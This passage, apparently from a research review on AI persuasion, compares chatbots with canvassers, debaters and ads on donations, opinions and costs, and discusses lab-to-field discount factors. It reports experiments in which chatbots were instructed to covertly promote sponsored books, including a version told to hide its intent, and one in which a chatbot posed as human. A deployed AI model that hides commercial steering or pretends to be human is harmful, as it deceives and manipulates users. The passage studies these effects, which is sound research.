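| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

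The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The final experiment measured donations. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

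This is the source of the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the lead stays at 14.7 pence, the AI was almost 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that range and a little over twice as effective at the high end.

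The canvassers also had to type to strangers, and they could not paste in prepared answers or start a message while waiting for a reply. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career, but in a typed chat they could not use their voice, facial expressions or pauses. The result is good evidence about fundraising by chat, but only weak evidence about doorstep fundraising.

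AI advice may not increase donations when nobody has told the AI to seek them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

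The researchers had asked the AI only to advise. When it suggested an amount, its average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Each average could be off by about £4, so the experiment can't exclude a modest effect in either direction. But it shows that an adviser can seem much more convincing without changing what people do, so ratings of convincingness are a poor substitute for measuring the amounts of money.

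### Short messages

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' average length and speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

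The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment. This fits the idea that the AI wins arguments about policy mostly by supplying more information. But the experiment changed message length and speed together, so it can't show what would happen when messages are short but instant, as they can be in a text exchange.

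A campaign that works through text messages or replies on social media can therefore expect a smaller advantage from replacing its human writers with AI, though the AI should still persuade people. The limited version's effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, which left it level with some of the world's best debaters, who had been paid to prepare for 16 hours. Few campaigns could hire such people, and none could hire enough to text a million voters.

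Results for single posts are similar. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Every participant saw six charity appeals of no more than 280 characters and could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first experiment, AI-written appeals received an average of 14.2% of the bonus each, compared with 12.7% for appeals by students trained in behavioural science. In the second, the figures were 13.3% for AI and 10.5% for ordinary people competing for a $10 prize.

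These gaps amount to less than a third of a cent per appeal. The appeals competed for the same 10 cents, so the results show which ones people preferred. They don't show whether AI would increase total giving or how much it could raise in a short format.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured only opinions when they limited the AI's length and speed. In the petition experiments, extra facts about an issue changed opinions without adding signatures, so an AI that has to write briefly might keep more of its advantage when it asks for money or a signature than when it tries to change opinions. A donation experiment with the same limits would test this guess.

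### Choosing a book

Buying something is a more familiar action than signing a petition, and it usually involves no political conviction. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the titles they saw as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20% of the time.

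| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored titles first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored titles | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The promoting chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
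| The promoting chatbot, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. Both groups used the same chat window and saw sponsored books in the same position, so the 34-point difference comes from the instruction to persuade. Chatting alone made little difference, and the AI adviser in the lottery experiment likewise did not change donations.

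The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged over all participants. Those who noticed no promotion scored zero. Promotion was noticed by 22.3% of participants with the openly promoting chatbot and 14.6% with the one that hid its intent. Most of those who noticed could also identify the sponsored books.

The table makes the effect of the labels look clearer than it is. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between 61.2% and 55.5%, but a simple confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They also collected the two results three weeks apart, in separate experiments, so the comparison isn't randomized. The labels may have helped somewhat, but most people still chose a sponsored book.

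After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. It may also mean that participants didn't care much which book they got. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar. It is easier to steer someone between two books, either of which they would trade for a dollar, than between two candidates they have known about for years. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books.

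Nearly everything participants knew about the books also came from the chatbot, because the researchers had asked them not to look for more information online. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added warnings about the other books or described them flatly. These tactics work best on someone with no other source of information, so a shopper who reads reviews or a voter who hears from both parties would be harder to steer.

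### What remains artificial

As in the opinion studies, the researchers in these experiments paid people for their attention. They also made it easy to act, usually within minutes of the conversation and on a page they had put in front of participants. In ordinary life, a person who wants to help has to find the petition or donation page first.

The actions also required little money or effort. The donations came out of bonuses that participants had just been told about, and people may give away a new bonus more readily than their wages. An AI that adds 21 pence to a donation when £1 is at stake would not necessarily add £21 when £100 is at stake. Voting costs no money but takes more effort than any of these tasks, and voting for a different party may conflict with an existing loyalty, which participants did not have when choosing an e-book.

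Each result also comes from a single sitting. A real campaign can return to the same person many times, which might strengthen its effect or try their patience. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising conversation, they could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the canvassers on how much participants donated.

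## Comparing survey and field results in campaign research

Researchers can measure how much an artificial setting inflates an effect by testing the same kind of message both there and in a real setting. Political scientists have done this with news stories, campaign ads and canvassing. Nobody has yet done it with a chatbot, so these older results are the best guide to how much of a survey effect carries over to real settings.

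### An old mismatch

In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland noted that experiments on persuasion repeatedly showed large changes of opinion, while surveys of real audiences suggested that the mass media changed few minds. Interviewers for these surveys asked people what they had heard or read and what they thought, and researchers looked for a link between the answers. The surveys involved no random assignment.

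Hovland argued that both could be right because they described different situations. An experimenter shows everyone the message, whereas a real audience chooses what to attend to and tends to choose messages it already agrees with. Experimenters usually ask for opinions within minutes, while survey interviewers may ask weeks later. Experimenters also pick topics on which opinions move fairly easily, since otherwise they would have nothing to measure, but surveys tend to ask about issues people have cared about for years. Many experiments took place in classrooms, where students may have assumed that the teacher endorsed the message. Real listeners also later talk to friends and family, who often share their original view.

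Most of this list applies to AI experiments too. Nearly all of them use forced exposure and ask for opinions immediately afterward. The subject seems to matter as much as Hovland thought. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opponents much further on the psychedelics ballot measure than on the presidential race, though the two experiments had different designs. Participants now come from paid panels instead of classrooms, but they may still trust a chatbot more because a university is running the study.

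### Real news against the same facts in a survey

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments with two real government announcements. In April 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the US health programme for older people, warned about its finances. It was reported in the news that Medicare's trust fund would run out long before that of Social Security, the state pension. A month earlier, the researchers had shown a short passage with the same facts to random groups in two online polls, and had asked everyone in the polls which programme would run short first. After the announcement, they asked people who had not read the passage the same question, to see whether they had learned the answer from the news. They repeated the comparison in autumn 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test for immigrants.

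Reading the passage raised the share of correct answers by 15 and 22 percentage points in the two Medicare polls, and by 15 points in the citizenship poll. The news had almost no effect on the public as a whole. The share of correct answers fell by 2 points in one Medicare poll, rose by 3 in the other and rose by 1 in the citizenship poll, and all three changes could be due to chance.

The results differed for people who probably saw the coverage. Barabas and Jerit identified them by checking whether their main news source had carried the facts or, in one poll that didn't ask about news sources, whether they had a degree. This group's share of correct answers rose by 13, 9 and 11 points relative to everyone else's. The average of 11 points is about two thirds of the 17 points that the survey passages produced.

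People's beliefs did not change along with their knowledge of the facts. The researchers also asked whether Medicare was in crisis or likely to cut benefits, and whether immigrants take jobs from people already in the country. The survey material shifted these beliefs by about 7 points on average, while the real news shifted them by about 1, even among people likely to have seen it. This gap matters for AI because Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts, and voters may remember what a chatbot told them without changing their opinions.

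None of these ratios is precise. People were not randomly assigned to see the news, and having a degree is a crude proxy for exposure. The 13-point gain in the first Medicare poll combines an 8-point rise among 53 people who probably saw the coverage with a 5-point fall among those who probably did not. Coverage that people missed is unlikely to have made them less informed. Barabas and Jerit call the differences between survey and real-world effects large but "statistically marginal". They counted only 54 stories about the Medicare warning in five weeks, far fewer than a war or a presidential race would get.

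### The same newspaper stories in a laboratory and at home

Three years later, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned both the message and the setting. They began with 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, who did not subscribe to the local newspaper.

The researchers offered half of the 12,000 voters $30 to come to a university computer room, and 417 came. A random group of them read four stories from a Sunday newspaper on a screen and then answered questions, while the rest answered the questions without reading anything. Of the other 6,000 voters, a random half received the newspaper free for a month, with the same stories in it. After two Sundays, the researchers mailed the same questions to all 6,000, and 1,135 replied.

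The stories were mostly critical of Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut the jobs and benefits of state workers. In the laboratory, 32% of the control group approved of the governor, compared with 23% of those who had read the stories. Among people who answered by post, 26% of those without the free paper approved of him, compared with 27% of those with it. Of the 17 questions, the stories had a statistically significant effect on six in the laboratory and on a different one at home. They had no significant effect in either setting on the other ten.

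Jerit and colleagues estimate that the average effect was 3 points larger in the laboratory than at home. They averaged the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so random error raises the average, and the smaller laboratory group had more random error. Based on their standard errors, chance alone would produce an average of about 3.6 points in the laboratory and 2.2 at home, a difference that accounts for nearly half the gap.

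The questions that the stories addressed provide better evidence. All four stories were relevant to five of the 17 questions, such as approval of the governor and whether state workers should pay toward their pensions. On those five, the average effect was about 8 points in the laboratory and about 0.4 points at home, counted in the same direction. That gives a discount factor of 0.05, although the home figure could easily be off by a few points.

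This ratio combines several losses. Some households presumably never opened the paper, others skipped those stories, and everyone who read them had days or weeks to forget. When the researchers looked only at people who replied by post within the first week, three of the four clear differences between laboratory and home were no longer statistically significant. A smaller group makes any difference harder to detect, and quick repliers may be more interested in politics. But the correlation between the laboratory and home effects also rose, from 0.21 to 0.43, which fits with forgetting being part of the gap.

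### Agreement in ranking and agreement in size

Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. From about 80 articles and manuscripts, they picked 12 pairs of studies that tested the same idea in the laboratory and in the field. Across 21 effects from these pairs, the rank correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in the laboratory usually had larger effects in the field.

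This doesn't contradict the Tallahassee result, because a rank correlation compares the order of effects, not their sizes. If every field effect were one tenth of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. Coppock and Green chose the measure because many of the pairs used outcomes with no common scale. In one pair, the laboratory researchers counted how many computer mazes people solved, and the field researchers timed children's running races. The 0.73 correlation is therefore evidence about which of two treatments will work better in the field, but it can't be used to calculate how much to discount laboratory effects.

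Coppock and Green's comparison is weaker evidence about politics than about economics. Most of the pairs tested things like bribery, bill-splitting and matched donations, and only two concerned political messages. Their main estimate used one of the 17 outcomes from the Tallahassee study, and the correlation fell to 0.56 when they included all 17. In nine of the 12 field studies, the researchers measured the outcome immediately, so effects had no time to fade.

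We also don't know which comparisons researchers ran but never published. Coppock and Green show how much this could matter with eight invented pairs, where leaving out two raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.76. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)* later lowered a related correlation, adjusted for sampling error, from 0.80 to 0.73 but left the rank correlation unchanged.

For AI, a large lead in a survey experiment is therefore more likely to carry over to real settings than the size of either effect. Claude's 14.7-pence lead over professional fundraisers gives some reason to expect that it would also raise more money than they would in real typed chats, but much less reason to expect the lead to be 14.7 pence there. When the difference is small, such as a point or two between two prompts, even the ranking may change.

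### Campaign contact and advertising

The largest body of field evidence covers the mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads on which campaigns spend most of their effort. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments on these methods with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that the methods have zero average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

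The nine new experiments tested door-to-door canvassing by the national organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. They increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and nearly all of them also found no effect on election-day choices. There was less evidence on television and online ads, for which Kalla and Broockman describe zero effect as a best guess.

The result can't be explained by rival campaigns persuading voters and cancelling each other out, because the experiments randomly assigned contact within the same electorate and opponents couldn't know whom to target in reply. Kalla and Broockman suggest instead that by the autumn of an election year, voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them.

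They did find effects where that explanation would lead us to expect them. Campaign contact changed votes in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and on ballot measures, where no party label appears. It also persuaded people months before a general election, but those effects disappeared by election day.

Campaigns can sometimes find persuadable voters by running early experiments and then focusing on the groups that respond. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman report that Working America gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state this way than with targeting based on polls and intuition. AI could make such early tests cheaper, but in some elections the researchers found no persuadable groups.

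Ads for presidential candidates have small effects even in surveys. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people, repeating the experiment every week during the race. They found small effects regardless of context. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight errors in the article's numbers, none of which changes a conclusion.

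In Chen and colleagues' survey, a single ad on college tuition gained 13.5 percentage points. The contrast with the previous result suggests that the topic can matter more than whether a study is done in a survey or in the field. A survey about a famous candidate already includes much of the resistance that a real campaign would meet, while a survey about an obscure policy includes little, so it would be a mistake to reduce both estimates by the same proportion when predicting field effects.

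Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital ads in the field and measured votes instead of survey answers. They randomly assigned areas to receive ads, which were shown more than 1.1 million times, and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. The effect was small, and they estimated it fairly precisely. Precinct totals include many people who never saw the ads, so the result measures the effect on the whole area rather than on someone who watched an ad.

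One exception comes from television. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned the timing and volume of about $2 million of television and radio advertising early in a 2006 race for governor. Daily polls showed strong effects that soon faded. This matches Kalla and Broockman's finding about early contact and shows that people watching television in everyday life can be persuaded, at least for a few days.

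Effects also seem larger in less prominent races. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, the political scientist Lynn Vavreck describes a study she did with two co-authors of television ads from 2000 to 2018. They found small effects for presidential candidates and larger ones for candidates for lower offices. They used polls and other records without random assignment, so some of the pattern may reflect where campaigns chose to advertise. Still, a chatbot campaign would probably achieve more in a state legislative race than in a presidential one.

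### Long conversations on the doorstep

The main exception to these small effects comes from *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in which the same two researchers, Broockman and Kalla, studied canvassers in Miami who had conversations of about ten minutes with voters at their doors. At randomly chosen homes, the canvassers encouraged people to think about a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with what transgender people go through. At the other homes, they talked about recycling.

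Of the 501 voters who took part, those who had discussed transgender people with canvassers were clearly less prejudiced afterwards, and the difference was still there three months later. The researchers measured this through online surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassing, which made it harder for participants to guess what anyone wanted to hear. But the voters had already agreed to answer surveys when the canvassers arrived, so they were more cooperative than the average voter.

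This matters for conversational AI because it shows that a single conversation outside a survey can change attitudes for months. Chatbots are also cheaper than canvassers. If the method worked as well in a chat window, the low discount factors from newspapers and campaign mail would be wrong for chatbots.

Chen and colleagues partially tested the method in their 2025 study. They based their chatbot's instructions on the training materials from this canvassing research, telling it to listen actively, acknowledge emotions and build rapport by showing vulnerability. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, the chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. A three-minute video of a teacher explaining his own support for the policy raised support just as much.

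A doorstep method delivered as text therefore had no visible advantage over a good video. But the typical participant typed only about 100 words in the whole chat, very little compared with a ten-minute talk. The canvasser's physical presence may also matter, or the fact that a stranger made the effort to come and listen. No one has compared a chatbot with doorstep canvassers on the same topic, so we can't tell which of these explains the result.

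Working America's canvassers also talked with people at their doors, but on average they changed no votes for candidates. Their visits differed from those in the Miami study in both subject and style of conversation, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. The election experiments are more relevant to a chatbot that argues for a presidential candidate in October. The Miami study is more relevant to a chatbot that discusses a group of people or a policy that voters have rarely thought about.

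### Publication bias and real losses

Publication bias, rather than the change of setting, can explain why an effect is smaller in a real programme than in a published study. Journals prefer striking results, so published effects are too large on average, and later trials will tend to find smaller ones wherever they take place.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, which are small changes to letters, forms and reminders intended to alter what people do. They compared trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest "nudge units" working with US governments. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government nudges raised it by 1.4. Taken at face value, the ratio gives a discount factor of 0.16.

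DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or about 5.1 of the 7.3 points. Without it, the academic average would be around 3.6 points and the ratio would be 0.39. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges themselves, so working at scale may explain little of it.

The large AI experiments need less of this correction. Many of them had thousands of participants, and the researchers often registered their main predictions in advance, so chance is less likely to have inflated the results. Applying 0.16 to them would partly correct for inflation they don't have. It would be more reasonable to apply it to a small study with one surprising result, or to the result for the most persuasive of a dozen prompts.

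### The range of discount factors

The comparisons that allow a calculation give very different ratios. The effects are in percentage points.

| What researchers compared | Effect in the survey, laboratory or journal | Effect outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned from news, among people likely to have seen it | 17 | 11 | 0.65 |
| Related beliefs, among the same people | 7 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
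| Facts learned from news, among everyone | 17 | Less than 1 | 0.04 |
| Opinions that the newspaper stories addressed, among people sent the paper | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Nudges, as published | 8.7 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Nudges, after allowing for selective publication | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.39 |

For votes between candidates in a general election, the field experiments imply a ratio of about zero, whatever the survey effect. For opinions on other subjects, the political comparisons are consistent with a ratio from near zero to about 0.2, averaged over everyone a campaign tries to reach. The 0.65 covers only people who probably received the message, and it measures learning a fact, which is easier than changing one's mind. With so few comparisons and such large sampling errors, we shouldn't read much into the difference between, say, 0.05 and 0.15.

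The ratios for everyone already include the people who ignored the message, so multiplying a chatbot's survey effect by uptake and then by 0.05 discounts for those people twice. Using the formula's separate steps requires a ratio for only the people who took the message in. The evidence for this ratio is the weakest, because only the news study provides one and it relied on a guess about who had seen what. Someone who has typed replies to a chatbot for ten minutes has certainly received its message, so the loss among such people may be smaller than for a delivered newspaper, which may go unread.

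No one has measured a discount factor for chatbots. Chen and colleagues had to assume that the survey effect of a conversation would carry over in full, while for video ads they relied on guesses from 12 experts, with a median of 14%. One reason for the missing measurement is that it would require a very large sample. Chen and colleagues' one-dollar ads led about 0.9% of viewers to have a conversation. If each conversation raised support by 5 percentage points, the effect per person reached would be about 0.04 points, and a simple comparison would need roughly 20 million people in each group to detect it reliably.

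The Miami canvassers' design avoids most of this. Researchers could wait until people had responded to an ad and started to chat, then randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect if most of them answered a later survey. To calculate a discount factor from the result, the researchers would also have to run the same chatbot with a paid panel, on the same topic and in the same weeks.

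## Allowing for people who choose not to take part

A campaign that wants voters to talk to its chatbot has to find them and get them to reply. Survey researchers skip this step by paying people to take part. Chen and colleagues (2025) combined two survey experiments with real recruitment costs and estimated that a chatbot persuades a voter for less money than an ad does. That estimate depends on one assumption that favors the chatbot, and the ad is far cheaper under a more balanced assumption.

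### The experiments behind the cost estimate

The first experiment, run on Prolific in December 2024, compared a chatbot with a teacher's three-minute film about in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. The chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, said it was AI in half of the conversations and pretended to be human in the other half. This made no difference to how persuasive it was.

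Five weeks later, 3,412 people answered the questions again. The chatbot had initially raised support for the tuition policy by 15.5 percentage points, and 6.9 points of that remained. The film's figures were almost identical, at 15.7 and 7.0. These numbers come from the appendix. For the same question, the article itself gives gains of about 13 points at first and 5 later, which are close to the averages across all three questions that participants answered about immigrants and college costs. The cost estimates below use 5 points. Using 7 would lower each of them by almost 30% without changing which method is cheaper.

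In the second experiment, in March 2025, the researchers replaced the film with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ad and the chatbot did about equally well on tuition, with gains of 19.1 and 20.3 points. The chatbot did slightly better in arguing against a $15 minimum wage (12.5 points to 9.7), and the ad did better on letting transgender people use the restroom of their choice (9.8 to 6.0). The average difference across the three issues was a tenth of a point. The researchers did not survey these participants again, so the lasting effect of 5 points comes from a single issue.

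### The price of a persuaded voter

The cost of a persuaded voter is the cost of one conversation, or one view of an ad, divided by the lasting effect. If a conversation costs $2.39 and leaves 5 more supporters per 100 people, each extra supporter costs $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48, which is the estimate for Prolific. The estimate rises to $53 for people who came through a Meta ad offering a dollar and $74 for those who came through an ad offering nothing. Chen and colleagues call these costs per vote, but they measured support for a policy, which is usually easier to change than a vote.

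The researchers first had to allow for people who would ignore the ad. They invited 17 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much this would reduce its effect, and 12 replied. The experts read that a video about an immigration reform had raised support by 16 points immediately after viewing. They then guessed how much of that increase would remain a day after people saw the video as a YouTube ad they could not skip. The median guess was that 14% would remain, and guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

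Chen and colleagues used the lowest because, they reasoned, real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. This reduced the ad's lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. Campaign practitioners told them that a thousand views cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so persuading one voter cost about $100.

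They left the chatbot's effect at 100% of its survey value, which they acknowledge may be too high. The table shows the cost per persuaded voter when the same discount applies to both methods.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | All of the survey effect survives | 14% survives | 1% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad, at practitioners' price | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
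| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering nothing | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |

The published comparison is between $100, from the last column, and $48 to $74, from the middle column. At the experts' median, the ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot costs between $340 and $530.

Applying the same discount to the ad and the chatbot may understate the chatbot's effect. A viewer can look away from an ad, but someone who types replies has read at least some of the messages, so more of the survey effect may survive. Even if all of it survives, the chatbot costs seven to ten times as much per persuaded voter as an ad that keeps 14% of its effect. The chatbot would be cheaper only if the ad kept less than about 2%. The price assumed for the ad may also be too high, since Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10 per thousand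 views. At those prices, an ad that keeps only 1% of its effect costs between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, and it is more useful as a bound than as an estimate. They assumed the worst case for the ad and the best case for the chatbot, and the chatbot still cost about half as much at best. Newer models don't change this result much. In their 2026 benchmark, they found chatbots about one and a half times as persuasive as an ad on immigration, which would lower the range from $48–$74 to $32–$49.

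The 14% is only the median of 12 expert guesses. The experts estimated how much of the effect would remain after one day, but the researchers applied their answers to an effect that had already faded for five weeks. This counts the first day's fading twice and makes the ad look slightly worse than it should.

The cost estimates for the chatbot are probably too low. Of the 248 people who took the paid Meta survey, 59% typed nothing, so they saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument. The $2.64 figure counts anyone who wrote at least once as having had a conversation. Requiring at least two messages raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation, or $73 per persuaded voter. The typical participant in the survey experiments wrote four times, and someone who types a single line and leaves probably won't be 5 points more likely to support the policy a month later.

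Cheaper recruitment is the most likely way for a chatbot to become more cost-effective than an ad. If an ad and a conversation have the same survey effect and the same discount, the conversation must cost no more than 5 cents, the price of one ad view, to match the ad. Computing alone cost about 5 cents per conversation in 2025, which would leave almost nothing for finding people and getting them to reply. This limit doesn't apply to assistants that people already consult for their own reasons, since nobody has to pay for those users' attention.

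### Uptake and scale

Meta showed the ad that offered no payment to 14,523 accounts. It led to 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything, an uptake of 0.4%. The ad that offered a dollar had an uptake of 0.9%, counting only people who wrote at least twice. At that rate, a lasting effect of 5 points on those who talk averages about 0.045 points per person reached.

If 14% of the YouTube ad's survey effect carried over to real settings, the ad would move support by 0.7 points per viewer, about 16 times as much as the offer of a chat. Even if only 1% carried over, it would move support by 0.05 points, slightly more than the offer. The chatbot has a large effect on the few people who use it, but about 99% of those who see the offer don't have a conversation.

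Prolific can't supply many more conversations. If all of its active American users talked to the chatbot and it had its full measured effect, the gain would be 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters, also assuming the full effect. If only 14% of the effect remained, the gain would be about 8,000. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers, which would gain 21,000 supporters if 1% of the effect remained and 294,000 if 14% did.

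Allowing for sampling error, the 0.9% uptake could be between about 0.7% and 1.1%, but this range applies only to one ad from one university over two days in March 2025. Universities usually get more responses than other organisations, so a campaign running the same ad might do worse. It might also do much better, because campaigns can test many versions of an ad and keep the best, and voters may be keener to talk about an election a week beforehand. An uptake of 3% wouldn't be surprising, and would raise the effect per person reached to 0.15 points, still well below the YouTube ad's 0.7.

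### Why the size of the audience matters so much

These figures illustrate Tappin's argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that audiences vary far more in size than messages do in persuasiveness. YouTube's potential audience was about 380 times the size of Prolific's, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was only about three times as persuasive as randomly chosen laypeople in experiments comparing the two. If a layperson's argument reached 100 times as many people as the AI's, its total effect would be more than 30 times that of the AI's.

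Hornik (2002) made a similar argument about public health two decades earlier, writing that the exposure a health campaign achieves predicts its success better than the quality of its messages does. Several well-known American programmes against heart disease had inconsistent results, and he suggested that they may not have reached people often enough. There was some evidence that programmes with heavier exposure had important effects. These programmes also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that exposure caused the success.

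The other half of the argument, that persuasiveness varies little, has experimental support. In *Notes on attention* (2025), Coppock summarizes his own and others' research as showing that people who receive a message move slightly toward it, by similar amounts across messages and people. He writes that the obvious next question is what makes people listen, and that political scientists know little about it. Conversations with AI are a partial exception to the pattern of small, similar effects, since survey experiments have found larger effects for them and clear differences between models.

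One reason to be careful with the exposure argument is that it describes differences between existing messages. A campaign usually has a fixed budget that buys a roughly fixed audience, so it can't simply decide to reach a hundred times as many people. If it can make its message twice as persuasive at no extra cost, it doubles its effect, however much audiences vary elsewhere. Doubling its audience would achieve the same effect, but improving the message is often easier.

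Audience size and persuasiveness can also be connected. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 US elections. It found signs that some progressive-minded creators were more persuasive per video because viewers trusted them and felt they knew them, while others inspired less trust but produced so much political content that it eventually had an effect. These analyses were exploratory, but the first group is a problem for anyone who measures exposure only by counting views, because the trust that makes each video more persuasive probably also keeps people watching.

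The measured reach of a campaign also depends on how exposure is defined. The unpaid Meta ad reached 14,523 accounts by one definition, 650 by another and 55 by a third. Impressions from video ads and chatbot campaigns aren't comparable, because seeing a video ad is most of what is required, while seeing an offer to chat achieves nothing unless the person goes on to use the chatbot.

AI might increase exposure directly by letting a campaign post far more material. Coppock describes experiments in which researchers gave people a set of headlines to choose from and varied the mix. People who saw more material from one side read more of it, which suggests that posting more wins attention. But everyone else can use AI to post more too. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and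 that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure. This forecast fits the uptake figures from Meta better than it fits chat assistants, which people open on their own.

### Letting participants choose

Researchers need to account for more than uptake, because people who accept a conversation may react to it differently from people who would decline. They can check this by adding a third group to the usual treatment and control groups and letting its members choose whether to have the conversation.

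Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed randomly assigning participants to three groups. One group must take the treatment, one can't have it, and one chooses whether to take it. Because assignment is random, each group should contain the same proportion of people who would choose the treatment if they could.

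Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

| Group | Share who chat with the AI | Support for the policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 40% |
| Forced | 100% | 50% |
| Free choice | 20% | 41% |

The forced group shows an average effect of 10 points, which is all that a standard survey experiment would report. To get the effect on people who want to chat, compare the free-choice group with the control group. The 80% who decline the chat don't have one in either group, so they can't explain the gap of 1 point. It must come from the 20% who accepted, and to raise the whole group's support by 1 point they must have moved by 5:

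(41 − 40) ÷ 0.20 = 5

For people who would decline, compare the forced group with the free-choice group. The willing 20% chat in both, so the gap of 9 points comes from the other 80%:

(50 − 41) ÷ 0.80 = 11.25

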